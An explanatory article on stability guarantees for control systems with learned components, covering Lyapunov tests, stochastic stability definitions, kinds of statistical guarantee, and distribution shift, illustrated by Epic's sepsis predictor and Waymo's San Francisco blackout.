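# Statistical and deterministic stability guarantees for AI-driven systems when the environment changes

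## What stability means when part of a system is learned

Control engineers make machines and processes hold a desired state, such as a room at 20 degrees, an aircraft at its altitude or a power grid at its frequency. A controller measures the current state, compares it with the target and applies a correction. The correction acts on the environment and so changes what the controller measures next, an arrangement called a closed loop. Engineers traditionally worked out the controller from a physical model of the process. In many newer systems, a machine-learning program estimates the model, or the controller itself, from recorded data. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) lists autonomous vehicles, robotics, medical decision-making and energy systems among the applications where stability is still hard to ensure.

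A closed loop is stable if, when disturbed from its intended state, it stays near that state or returns to it. A stability guarantee is a claim that a particular loop is stable, together with the argument for that claim. When part of the loop is learned, the argument must show that the learned estimates are accurate enough for the loop to be stable. A finite amount of data can establish this accuracy only with some probability and only for conditions like those that produced the data. Researchers disagree about what a guarantee is worth after the environment changes. Some of this disagreement is about words, because "stable" has several meanings when the loop involves chance, and a loop can be stable in one sense and unstable in another.

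### Lyapunov's test

In a deterministic system, a rule x(t+1) = f(x(t)) carries each state to the next. Let x(t) be the state at step t, measured as a deviation from the target, so that the target is x = 0. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) defines the target as stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that any run starting within δ of the target stays within ε of it forever. The target is asymptotically stable if, in addition, runs that start close enough converge to it.

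Checking stability directly would mean following every run forever. In the 1890s, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove it by checking single steps instead. His method uses what is now called a Lyapunov function, V, a continuous function of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, rather like stored energy. If V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ 0 at every state in some region around the target, the target is stable. If the difference is strictly negative everywhere in that region except at the target, the target is asymptotically stable. The proof uses the set of nearby states where V is at most some small value β. A run that begins inside this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise, and a small enough β makes the set fit inside any tolerance.

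The inequality must hold at every state in the region, and f is the rule that the real system follows. If a designer has only a learned approximation of f, verifying the inequality for the approximation does not guarantee that it holds for the real system.

For a linear system x(t+1) = A·x(t), where A is a matrix, stability can be checked by calculation. Bof and colleagues show that the target is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue λ of A (roughly, a factor by which A stretches or shrinks the state in some direction) satisfies |λ| < 1. Learning methods use this condition. Drgoňa and colleagues describe a technique in which a neural network translates measurements into coordinates where the motion is approximately linear, and a learned matrix then predicts the next step. Training on prediction error alone does not ensure that this matrix is stable, so designers build it in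 a form that keeps every |λ| < 1 whatever the data. This makes the model stable, but whether the real loop is also stable depends on how much the model differs from the real system.

### A controller built on one estimate

Take a process with one state and one unknown constant a:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t),

where u(t) is the controller's action. The designer estimates a from data, obtains â, and tries to cancel the motion with u(t) = −â·x(t). According to the model, the next state is (â − â)·x(t), which is zero. The model therefore shows a perfectly stable loop for every possible value of â, including absurd ones. The real loop follows

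x(t+1) = (a − â)·x(t).

With V(x) = x², one step changes V by ((a − â)² − 1)·x², which is negative only if |a − â| is below 1. At exactly 1 the deviation neither grows nor shrinks, but this case has probability zero in what follows. Suppose a is 1.5, so that without control the deviation grows by half at each step. An estimate of 1.2 gives a loop factor of 0.3, and the deviation dies out within a few steps. An estimate of 0.4 gives a factor of 1.1, and after 50 steps the deviation has grown more than a hundredfold.

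The estimation error a − â varies from one data set to another. Suppose it has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.4. The loop is unstable when the error exceeds 1 in size, or 2.5 standard deviations, which happens for 1.2% of data sets.

If the environment changes after training so that a rises by 0.6 while the controller stays the same, the loop factor becomes the old error plus 0.6. Any error above 0.4 then makes the loop unstable, and the share of data sets that yield an unstable loop rises from 1.2% to 15.9%. If a rises by 1.1, the share is 59.9%. Even a perfect estimate would then give an unstable loop, and the other 40.1% of loops are stable only because their estimates of a were more than 0.1 too high before the change.

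These percentages are probabilities over the random draw of the data. Each individual controller is either stable or unstable, and remains so until a or â changes. An operator who installs one has a loop that either recovers from every disturbance or amplifies every disturbance. The 1.2% is the chance that the procedure draws a data set that produces an unstable controller, not the fraction of time that the loop misbehaves.

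### When chance acts at every step

Many loops are also subject to chance while they run, because sensors are noisy, messages get lost, or a learning program keeps revising its own parameters. The state then follows a random path, and mathematicians have defined stability for such paths in several ways.

*Lyapunov Criterion for Stochastic Systems and Its Applications in Distributed Computation* (Qin, Cao and Anderson, 2019) defines two kinds of stability for stochastic systems. A target is stable in probability if, for any distance ε, the chance that a run ever strays further than ε from it tends to zero as the starting point moves closer to the target. It is almost surely asymptotically stable if runs converge to it with probability one. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021), which builds neural-network models of dynamical systems with stability in mind, treats almost sure stability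 as the direct counterpart of deterministic stability because it concerns each run. Mean-square stability instead requires the squared distance from the target, averaged over all possible runs, to go to zero.

A simple example shows that a system can be stable under one of these definitions and unstable under another. Let x(t+1) = g(t)·x(t), where the loop factor g(t) is drawn afresh at each step and equals 0.5 with probability 1 − p and 3 with probability p. The loop usually halves the deviation but occasionally triples it.

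In this example, each step multiplies the state x by a random factor g, drawn independently, which is 3 with probability p and 0.5 otherwise. After K steps, the state is its starting value times the product of K factors. The logarithm of that product is a sum, so by the law of large numbers the average of ln g converges to its expected value in almost every run. Smith and Bamieh (2019) show in *Stochasticity in Feedback Loops* that the state shrinks to zero at a geometric rate when this long-run average is negative. Almost-sure stability therefore requires (1 − p)·ln 0.5 + p·ln 3 < 0, which holds for p below about 0.387. Mean-square stability is stricter. Because the draws are independent, each step multiplies the average of x² by the average of g², so stability requires 0.25·(1 − p) + 9·p < 1, which holds only for p below about 0.086.

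| Chance p of a factor of 3 | Average of ln g | Average of g² | Almost surely stable | Mean-square stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.60 | 0.69 | yes | yes |
| 0.10 | −0.51 | 1.13 | yes | no |
| 0.40 | +0.02 | 3.75 | no | no |

In the middle row, where p = 0.10, a typical run has ten triplings and ninety halvings in its first hundred steps and ends more than twenty orders of magnitude below its starting point. But the mean square grows about 130,000-fold over the same steps. All of that growth comes from extremely rare runs with many more triplings than usual. A run needs at least 39 triplings in a hundred steps to finish above where it began, and the chance of that is below one in ten trillion.

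No realistic number of test runs would reveal the growth. Smith and Bamieh encountered a milder version of this problem in simulation. They drew loop factors from a distribution with a mean of 1.028 and followed 200 paths. The paths headed for zero while the true mean rose. By step 300, a path had only a 0.0002 chance of exceeding the true mean, so the average of the 200 paths fell below it. Anyone who used those paths to assess mean-square stability would have reached the wrong answer.

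Which sense of stability an engineer should want depends on how much harm a failure does and who bears it. Smith and Bamieh regard mean-square stability as a very strong requirement and often prefer a condition on the median. They compare the choice to gambling, where the gambler cares about the median, which governs the chance of making a profit, while the house cares about the mean, which measures its exposure. But the weaker conditions can make a loop look safer than it is. Smith and Bamieh also show that feedback of purely random sign and size, with the right variance, drives the median of some otherwise divergent processes to zero, and they warn against using it as a controller because the excursions on the way could be extremely large. Noise can also have a stabilizing effect in continuous time. According to *Stability for the stochastic heat equation with multiplicative noise via finite-dimensional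 feedback* (2026), noise that multiplies the state can destroy mean-square stability or bring about almost-sure stability, depending on its strength. *Long-Time Stability Analysis for Stochastic Evolution Equations with Multiplicative Noise* (2026) gives the same reason as the middle row of the table, which is that rare but large fluctuations can keep the averages from falling even though almost every path still decays.

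Lyapunov's method also works for random loops, but V only has to fall on average, given the current state, rather than at every step, and the conclusion becomes a probability. Qin and colleagues, citing earlier work by the mathematician Harold Kushner, state that if V never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches a level λ is at most V(x(0))/λ. At p = 0.05, V = x² falls on average, so a run that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10. At p = 0.10, V = x² no longer falls on average, but V = |x| does, because |x| is multiplied by 0.75 on average at each step. The chance of ever reaching 10 is then at most 10%. The chance of straying far can therefore have a useful limit even when the mean square grows indefinitely.

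Many real control loops cannot have a bound that holds for all future time. If a new disturbance of unlimited possible size arrives at each step, one will eventually push the state past any fixed limit. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) therefore uses a finite-horizon definition, in which the largest deviation up to step K stays within a limit M with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee must specify K because the chance of staying within M can fall as K grows. If each step carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance of exceeding M, the chance of staying within it would be about 99% over a hundred steps and about 37% over ten thousand.

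The two scalar loops are more similar than they look, but their stability depends heavily on when the error is drawn. Errors redrawn at every step average out, while an error fixed in the controller persists. If the loop redraws the Gaussian error, with standard deviation 0.4, at each step, the average squared factor is 0.16 and the loop is mean-square stable. If the error is instead drawn once, when the designer fits the controller, 1.2% of the loops are permanently unstable. With the rise of 0.6 added, the redrawn loop has an average squared factor of 0.52 and is still mean-square stable, while 15.9% of the fixed loops diverge.

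A stability guarantee for random errors also gives a limited guarantee for fixed ones. A lemma in *Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise* (2020) applies to a loop with factor A plus a random error of variance α, redrawn at each step. If that loop is mean-square stable, it is also stable with any fixed error of size up to √(A² + α) − |A|. For A = 0 and α = 0.16, this covers fixed errors up to 0.4, or one standard deviation. The error is larger than that in nearly a third of data sets. To cover larger fixed errors, a designer has to show mean-square stability under more noise than they expect.

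The description "statistically stable" is incomplete without the sense of stability (almost sure, mean-square, in probability, or up to a stated horizon) and the source of randomness (the data used to build the controller, the disturbances during operation, or both).

### Three kinds of guarantee

Guarantees also differ in strength. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds. A deterministic guarantee is a claim that no failure occurs for any case in a stated set. A probabilistic guarantee is a claim that failure has at most a stated probability under a known distribution. A statistical guarantee is a bound on the failure probability that is inferred from samples and holds only with a stated confidence.

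The controller built on one estimate can have a deterministic, probabilistic or statistical guarantee. "The loop is stable for every estimation error no larger than 0.8" is deterministic, and it is true. Its weakness is that the designer must justify the 0.8 bound on the error. If the justification comes from data, the premise of the proof is statistical even though the proof is not. "At most 1.3% of data sets yield an unstable loop" is probabilistic, and it relies on knowing that the error is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.4. Suppose instead that the designer knows only that the error is Gaussian and has estimated its standard deviation as 0.4 by repeating the estimation on 30 independent data sets. The true standard deviation could well be larger. Standard formulas put it below about 0.51 with 95% confidence, and at 0.51 roughly 5% of data sets yield an unstable loop. The statistical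 guarantee is therefore "at most about 5%, with 95% confidence". This percentage is higher than the probabilistic one, although the loop is the same, because it allows for the error in estimating the standard deviation from 30 data sets.

Bensalem and colleagues write the statistical guarantee in the form

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

The error here is the probability that the learned component gives a wrong answer, judged against the ground truth, on an input from the distribution it meets in operation. ε is the largest failure probability that the user will tolerate. The outer P refers to the samples, and δ is the chance that the samples were misleading and the claim is false. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, more than 95% of the data sets gathered in the same way would support a true claim that the component fails on at most one input in a hundred. More data can shrink ε or δ. Multiplying the numbers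 in "99% safe with 95% confidence" is a mistake, because the first describes how the component performs and the second describes how reliable the samples are. Bensalem and colleagues use the same form for whole systems, replacing the single right answer with a requirement written in a formal language, such as "the vehicle never enters an occupied crossing".

They concede that the statistical guarantee is the weakest of the three, but argue that nothing stronger is available, because uncertainty about the environment makes deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice and there are no practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees. This is hard to argue with for an open environment such as a city street. It is less convincing for a loop in which physics limits how far a parameter can move, because an engineer can then specify the set of cases without relying on a sample.

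The choice reflects two views of safety, which Bensalem and colleagues call "binary" and "probabilistic". The binary view holds that a system has a definite boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and that the engineer's job is to find it and keep the system on the safe side. Bensalem and colleagues favour the probabilistic view, which holds that modern systems are too complex for anyone to locate the boundary precisely, and that engineers should measure safety as the frequency of failure in observed data. They allow that the binary view may hold for traditional systems with simple, predictable behaviour.

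Much of the dispute over learned controllers comes from this contrast, and the scalar loop suggests why it persists. The loop is either stable or unstable, as the binary view holds. But the designer cannot see a and has to reason from the share of data sets that are misleading, as the probabilistic view holds. People who want a proof about the loop will consider a failure rate irrelevant, while people who doubt that anyone can know a will consider the proof useless. The two views are at least compatible when the environment doesn't change, because the failure rate then keeps its meaning over time.

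### Distributions and the ways they shift

A frequency measured in past data carries over to the future only if the future resembles the past in the right respect. The usual assumption is that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. A shuffled stack of photographs is exchangeable because any photograph was as likely to come last as first, so the errors on those already seen help predict the error on the next. Conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a bound covering the next error with a chosen probability, relies on this assumption. Successive states of a closed loop generally violate it. In the loop that halves or triples its state, the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25 can occur but its reverse cannot, because the state never doubles. Treating whole runs from independent starts as the data points can restore exchangeability,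 but leaves far fewer data points.

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the data and the one met in operation. In a covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, a camera system might misread 0.1% of clear images and 5% of foggy ones. If 2% of images are foggy, it misreads about 0.2% of all images. On a coast where 30% are foggy, it misreads about 1.6%, although neither the camera nor the effect of fog has changed. Bensalem and colleagues make this dependence on input frequency explicit by defining failure probability as the total frequency, in operation, of the inputs on which the component is wrong.

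In a concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes. The rise in *a* is an example, because the same action in the same state now leads to a different next state. Similarly, a delivery drone that picks up a heavier parcel responds more slowly to the same thrust.

A policy-induced shift is a change that the system causes through its own actions or through an update to its controller. For example, routing software that sends drivers down a fast street can make that street slow. "Policy-induced" describes the cause of a shift, while "covariate" and "concept" describe its form, so more than one label can apply. If a new controller drives a vehicle faster, the vehicle reaches states that were rare in the old data, which is also a covariate shift. If other drivers begin to react differently to the vehicle, there is a concept shift as well.

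## How learned estimates fail when the environment changes

After a covariate shift or a concept shift, a learned estimate can fail in several ways, and the remedy depends on which. Data from the new conditions will correct an estimate whose training data lacked them, but won't help much when a thousand vehicles request assistance in the same hour. Engineers also have to distinguish a failure of the estimate from a failure of the system that uses it, because a cautiously designed system can work despite a poor estimate, and a system can fail even when most of its estimates are right.

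### Inputs beyond the data

A learning program fits an estimate to the cases it has, and the estimate gives an answer everywhere else too. Suppose a process follows

x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) + 0.5·x(t)³ + u(t),

and every recorded deviation is 0.3 or smaller. In that range the cubic term contributes at most 0.0135, against 0.45 from the linear term, so a little sensor noise hides it. A designer who sees only a linear process applies u(t) = −1.5·x(t), and the real loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t)³. From a starting deviation of 1, the state goes to 0.5 and then 0.06. From 1.5, it goes to 1.7, 2.4, 6.9 and 167. With V(x) = x² as the Lyapunov function, V falls only while |x| is below √2, or about 1.41, and the recorded data give almost no hint of where that limit lies.

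The process itself has not changed, but the new inputs lie where there were no data at all, which is an extreme form of covariate shift. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government, nobody should trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. But it is difficult to know where coverage ends. In the cubic example, the designer can at least see that the data stop at 0.3. Camera images have no such obvious edge, because every image is far from every other when a program compares them pixel by pixel. Many projects also reuse data that someone collected for another purpose, without clear boundaries. Some programs detect unfamiliar inputs, but they don't catch all of them.

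### Correlations that hold only in the data

An estimate can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. The National Academies describe a program for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of each animal, and snow appears in 95% of the bear photographs and 5% of the dog photographs. The rule "snow means bear" is then right 95% of the time, and about as often on held-out photographs from the same collection, so the usual test does not reveal the flaw. In summer, with no snow, the rule labels every animal a dog, and its accuracy drops to 50%.

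A bear's shape is as good a clue in summer as in winter, so a program that used the shape would have kept working. To detect when a program relies on a shortcut instead, the National Academies suggest altering backgrounds or other irrelevant parts of the input. If the program's answers change, it was relying on those parts.

A less obvious shortcut probably contributed to a well-known failure in medicine. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital software, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores for 27,697 patients in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance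 that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random scores. The program sent alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552).

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but it used a different definition of sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the validation, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics, so the program had learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had stepped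 in. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the program used antibiotics as a predictor. An antibiotic order is good evidence of sepsis in old records, but it is useless as an early warning because the clinician already suspects an infection.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.62 when counting every prediction made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, when predictions made after clinicians had recognized the condition were left out. The case is weak evidence about a shift in patients, because nothing in it shows that Michigan's patients differed from those in Epic's data. It is much better evidence that an accuracy figure does not carry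 over when the estimate is used for a different purpose.

In Michigan, the alerts added little to patients' care. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 7%, both triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics from their clinicians. But *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, describes a randomized trial in one emergency department that combined a sepsis warning with an automatic notice to a pharmacist. The warning came from Epic's program, according to the medical news site ContagionLive. Among the trial's 598 patients, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The trial tested the score and the pharmacist together, so its result is evidence about the combination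 rather than the score alone. Even a poor score could produce this result if someone acts quickly on the correct alerts.

### Rare cases that become common

The camera on the foggy coast made more errors only because a rare condition had become common. This effect is larger when the error rates on common and rare cases are further apart. For example, if a system errs on 1% of common cases and 30% of rare ones, its overall error rate is about 1.3% (0.99·1% + 0.01·30%) when rare cases are 1% of the total, and 6.8% when they are 20%.

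Training tends to produce this imbalance. When 99% of cases are common, cutting the error on them by 0.1 percentage points lowers the overall error as much as cutting the error on rare cases by 9.9 points. The two models below have the same overall error on the old mix, so a procedure that minimizes overall error could produce either.

| Model | Error on common cases | Error on rare cases | Overall error, 1% rare | Overall error, 20% rare |
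|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 6.8% |
| B | 1.1% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 4.9% |

The National Academies list three causes of distribution shift: training data that miss part of the operational domain (the range of conditions engineers designed the system for), training in a simulator that differs from reality, and a change in the mix of cases. Their example of the third is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with many military veterans or rural patients.

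They conclude that today's learned components do not meet the standards for safety-critical systems, because the statistical assumptions behind them give too little weight to rare events. They want engineers to redesign the components so that accuracy stays at a verified level throughout the operational domain. One approach is to list scenarios, set an accuracy target for each and collect enough data to meet it. Such targets would distinguish model A from model B, which the overall error cannot do. But someone has to think of each scenario and find enough examples of it, and both are hard for rare events.

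The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from Epic's sepsis program before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after it, 21% did (1,363 of 6,634).

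Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many low-risk patients were missing from the later count. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered alerts, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues documented a sudden change in the load on staff but did not measure the alerts' accuracy. The extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

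### A relation that changes

When the relation between input and outcome changes, the old data become misleading as well as incomplete. In the earlier loop x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), suppose that a rises from 1.5 to 2.7. A controller with a perfect estimate of the old value now has a loop factor of 1.2, so the deviation grows. The designer then refits the estimate to all observations, old and new, with equal weight. If w is the share of new observations, the estimate becomes 1.5 + 1.2·w and the loop factor becomes 1.2·(1 − w), which is below 1 only when w exceeds one sixth. A larger set of old data therefore delays the repair. With 1,000 old observations, the designer needs more than 200 new ones to make the loop stable, and with 100,000, more than 20,000. Discarding the old data would avoid the delay, but the designer must first know that a has changed.

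In practice, this mechanism often occurs together with others. The National Academies describe a robot whose success rate at grasping objects dropped drastically after changes to the scene or to the shape of its gripper. A new scene gives the robot unfamiliar images, while a new gripper changes the effect of each movement, so the robot would fail to grasp objects even if it perceived the scene perfectly.

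The relation can also differ between places at the same time. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined the variables that doctors use to identify sepsis across nine services of one hospital. The share of variables with a statistically significant association with sepsis was 95.1% in the emergency department and 37.7% in intensive care. Sample size may explain some of this gap, since smaller groups of patients yield fewer significant results. Lactate, a blood measurement, was the only variable with a consistent association in all nine services. Scores with fixed rules lost accuracy where their variables became uninformative, while the accuracy of machine-learning models varied less.

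Epic's second version of its sepsis program, released in 2022, lets each hospital refit the model to its own past patients. The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had refitted the model. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and the new version performed better at every site. But Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier methodological problems, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from refitting.

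### Confidence that stays high

Many systems attach a confidence to each estimate so that a vehicle, for example, can slow down when confidence is low. This protects against bad estimates only if confidence falls when accuracy does, and often it doesn't. A common kind of classifier computes a score z from the input and reports 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as the probability of a class. Suppose z = 2x, fitted to inputs between −2 and 2. At x = 2 the reported probability is 98.2%. At x = 5, where there are no data, it is 99.995%. The classifier's confidence rises with distance from the boundary between the two classes, regardless of how much data there is at that distance.

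A model is well calibrated if events to which it assigns probability p occur with frequency p. According to the National Academies, calibration needs comparatively little data, but the data should match the conditions of operation as closely as possible. The change of mix shows why this match matters. If model A assigns 98.7% confidence to every case, that figure is right for the old mix but too high for the new one, where accuracy is 93.2%. If it assigns 99% to common cases and 70% to rare ones, both figures remain right, and average confidence falls to 93.2% along with accuracy. So a model that can distinguish the two kinds of case can stay calibrated when the mix changes, but not when the relation changes, because that alters the error rates.

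Users also have to turn a probability into an action, usually by setting a threshold, and a threshold that works in one environment can fail in another even when the model is good. Wong and colleagues found the score at which the second version of Epic's program caught 60% of sepsis cases at each of several hospitals. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

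The thresholds could differ this much even if the scores were well calibrated. Where sepsis is hard to distinguish from other illness, a well-calibrated model gives low scores even to patients who have sepsis. Consistent with this, Michigan had both the lowest AUC and the lowest threshold. The threshold is part of the system that uses the estimate, and each hospital has to set its own.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common the condition is. At Michigan's threshold, 13% of alerts were correct, and sepsis occurred in 4.1% of the encounters analysed. If that rate fell to MetroHealth's 1.8%, and the program still recognized patients with and without sepsis as well as before, only about 6% of alerts would be correct, roughly half the share staff had learned to expect.

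### Errors that arrive together

An average error rate doesn't show when the errors occur. Suppose a vehicle's camera system misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the vehicle brakes if the system detects the pedestrian in any of ten successive frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten frames is one in 10²⁰. If the system instead misses the same 1% of pedestrians in every frame, perhaps because their dark clothing blends into the road at night, the chance is one in a hundred, although the average error rate is still 1%. A change in the environment, such as nightfall or fog, can turn scattered misses into persistent ones and make a backup sensor fail at the same time.

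Copies of one program can also have problems at the same time. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle needs remote help 1% of the time, and 30 people are available to provide it. If the needs are independent, about ten vehicles need help at any moment, and the chance that more than 30 do is below one in a million. Suppose, however, that a city-wide event occurs 0.1% of the time and raises each vehicle's chance of needing help to 10%. The long-run average rises only from 1% to 1.009%, but during the event about 100 vehicles need help from the same 30 people.

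Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stood at dark intersections with their hazard lights on (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of the blackout. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request human confirmation before proceeding. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. As the blackout went on, the company paused its service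 and had the cars pull over.

On this account, the cars mostly interpreted the intersections adequately, but the shared backup failed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly said that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Requesting help is sensible when one car is uncertain, but a staff large enough for an ordinary day is too small when a single cause makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once.

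Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, stalled cars or wrong decisions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the 7,000 crossings. At a hearing in January, a company representative told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). But city officials said their dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports.

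In the article Cyprus Mail published, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the federal government should make sure remote operations have their own backup for catastrophic failures. Waymo instead chose to reduce the demand on its remote staff. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage so that cars at dark signals do not have to contact them, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check when all the cars face the same unusual conditions, so an error in their shared software or in the notice could affect many of them at once.

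A regulator can more bluntly shrink the operational domain. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Such an order removes the risk on those roads whether the fault lies in the cars' estimates or in the system around them.

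## The case for worst-case guarantees

California's freeway order removed a danger after it had appeared. Many control engineers want to rule out such dangers in advance. They think a designer should specify the disturbances and model errors that the loop may encounter, called admissible, and prove that none of them can destabilise it. This deterministic guarantee does not depend on how often each admissible case occurs, so a covariate shift cannot weaken it. Fog made the coastal camera system err about eight times as often, but a proof that covered foggy images would still hold there.

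Testing cannot replace such a proof, because a region contains infinitely many states and tests can check only finitely many. In the cubic example, V fell at every recorded state but rose beyond √2. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about neural networks, which can satisfy Lyapunov's conditions at every sampled state and violate them in between. *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) describes rigorous guarantees as most important in aerospace and in robots that work near people.

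### Planning for the worst error

Robust control is the branch of engineering that produces these proofs. The designer writes the closed loop as

x(t+1) = f̂(x(t)) + e(t),

where f̂ is the model with its controller and e(t) is everything the model gets wrong, including outside disturbances. The designer assumes that the error never exceeds a bound r, which may depend on the state, and then looks for a Lyapunov function V such that

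V(f̂(x) + e) − V(x) < 0 for every x ≠ 0 in the region and every e with |e| ≤ r(x).

This condition strengthens Lyapunov's inequality by requiring V to decrease even if an adversary chooses the error at each step. The designer must also check that trajectories cannot leave the region.

The proof's guarantee depends on how the error behaves near the target. In the loop built on one estimate, the error was (a − â)·x, which vanishes at the target, so the loop returns there whenever |a − â| stays below 1. In the loop x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + e(t), the error can be as large as 0.1 even at the target, so the deviation is certain to shrink only while |x| is above 0.2. The loop settles to within about 0.2 of the target but isn't guaranteed to come closer. Doubling the error bound r doubles that distance.

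Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train neural controllers to meet a continuous-time version of the condition. In its simplest form it reads

∇V(x)·f̂(x) + |∇V(x)|·r(x) ≤ −ω(x) whenever |x| ≥ μ.

f̂ is the velocity that the model predicts, and ∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest. The first term is the rate at which V changes according to the model. The second is the most that an error of size r can add to that rate, which happens when the error points in the direction of ∇V. The sum must stay below zero by a margin ω(x), except within a distance μ of the target. Wei and colleagues stress that this does not certify an unknown system. The guarantee is "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself", so it is deterministic if r is a hard limit and only highly probable if r holds with high probability.

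### Checking a neural controller

When the controller or V is a neural network, a computer has to check the inequality. One way is constraint solving, in which a program called an SMT solver searches for a state that violates the inequality. If the solver establishes that no such state exists, the inequality is proved. If it finds one, the designer adds that state to the training data and tries again. The designer often has to simplify the problem for the solver, for example by replacing a sine with a polynomial. Some solvers also return an inconclusive answer, which means only that some state violates a slightly loosened version of the inequality.

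Another approach uses the structure of the network. Many networks consist of units that output max(0, z), so each unit is either off or passes its input through. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) represent each unit that could be in either state by a variable that is 0 or 1. They divide the region into cells and compute an upper bound on the change in V in each cell. If every bound is negative, V decreases everywhere in the region. They also construct V to be positive away from the target however it is trained, so they only have to check that it decreases.

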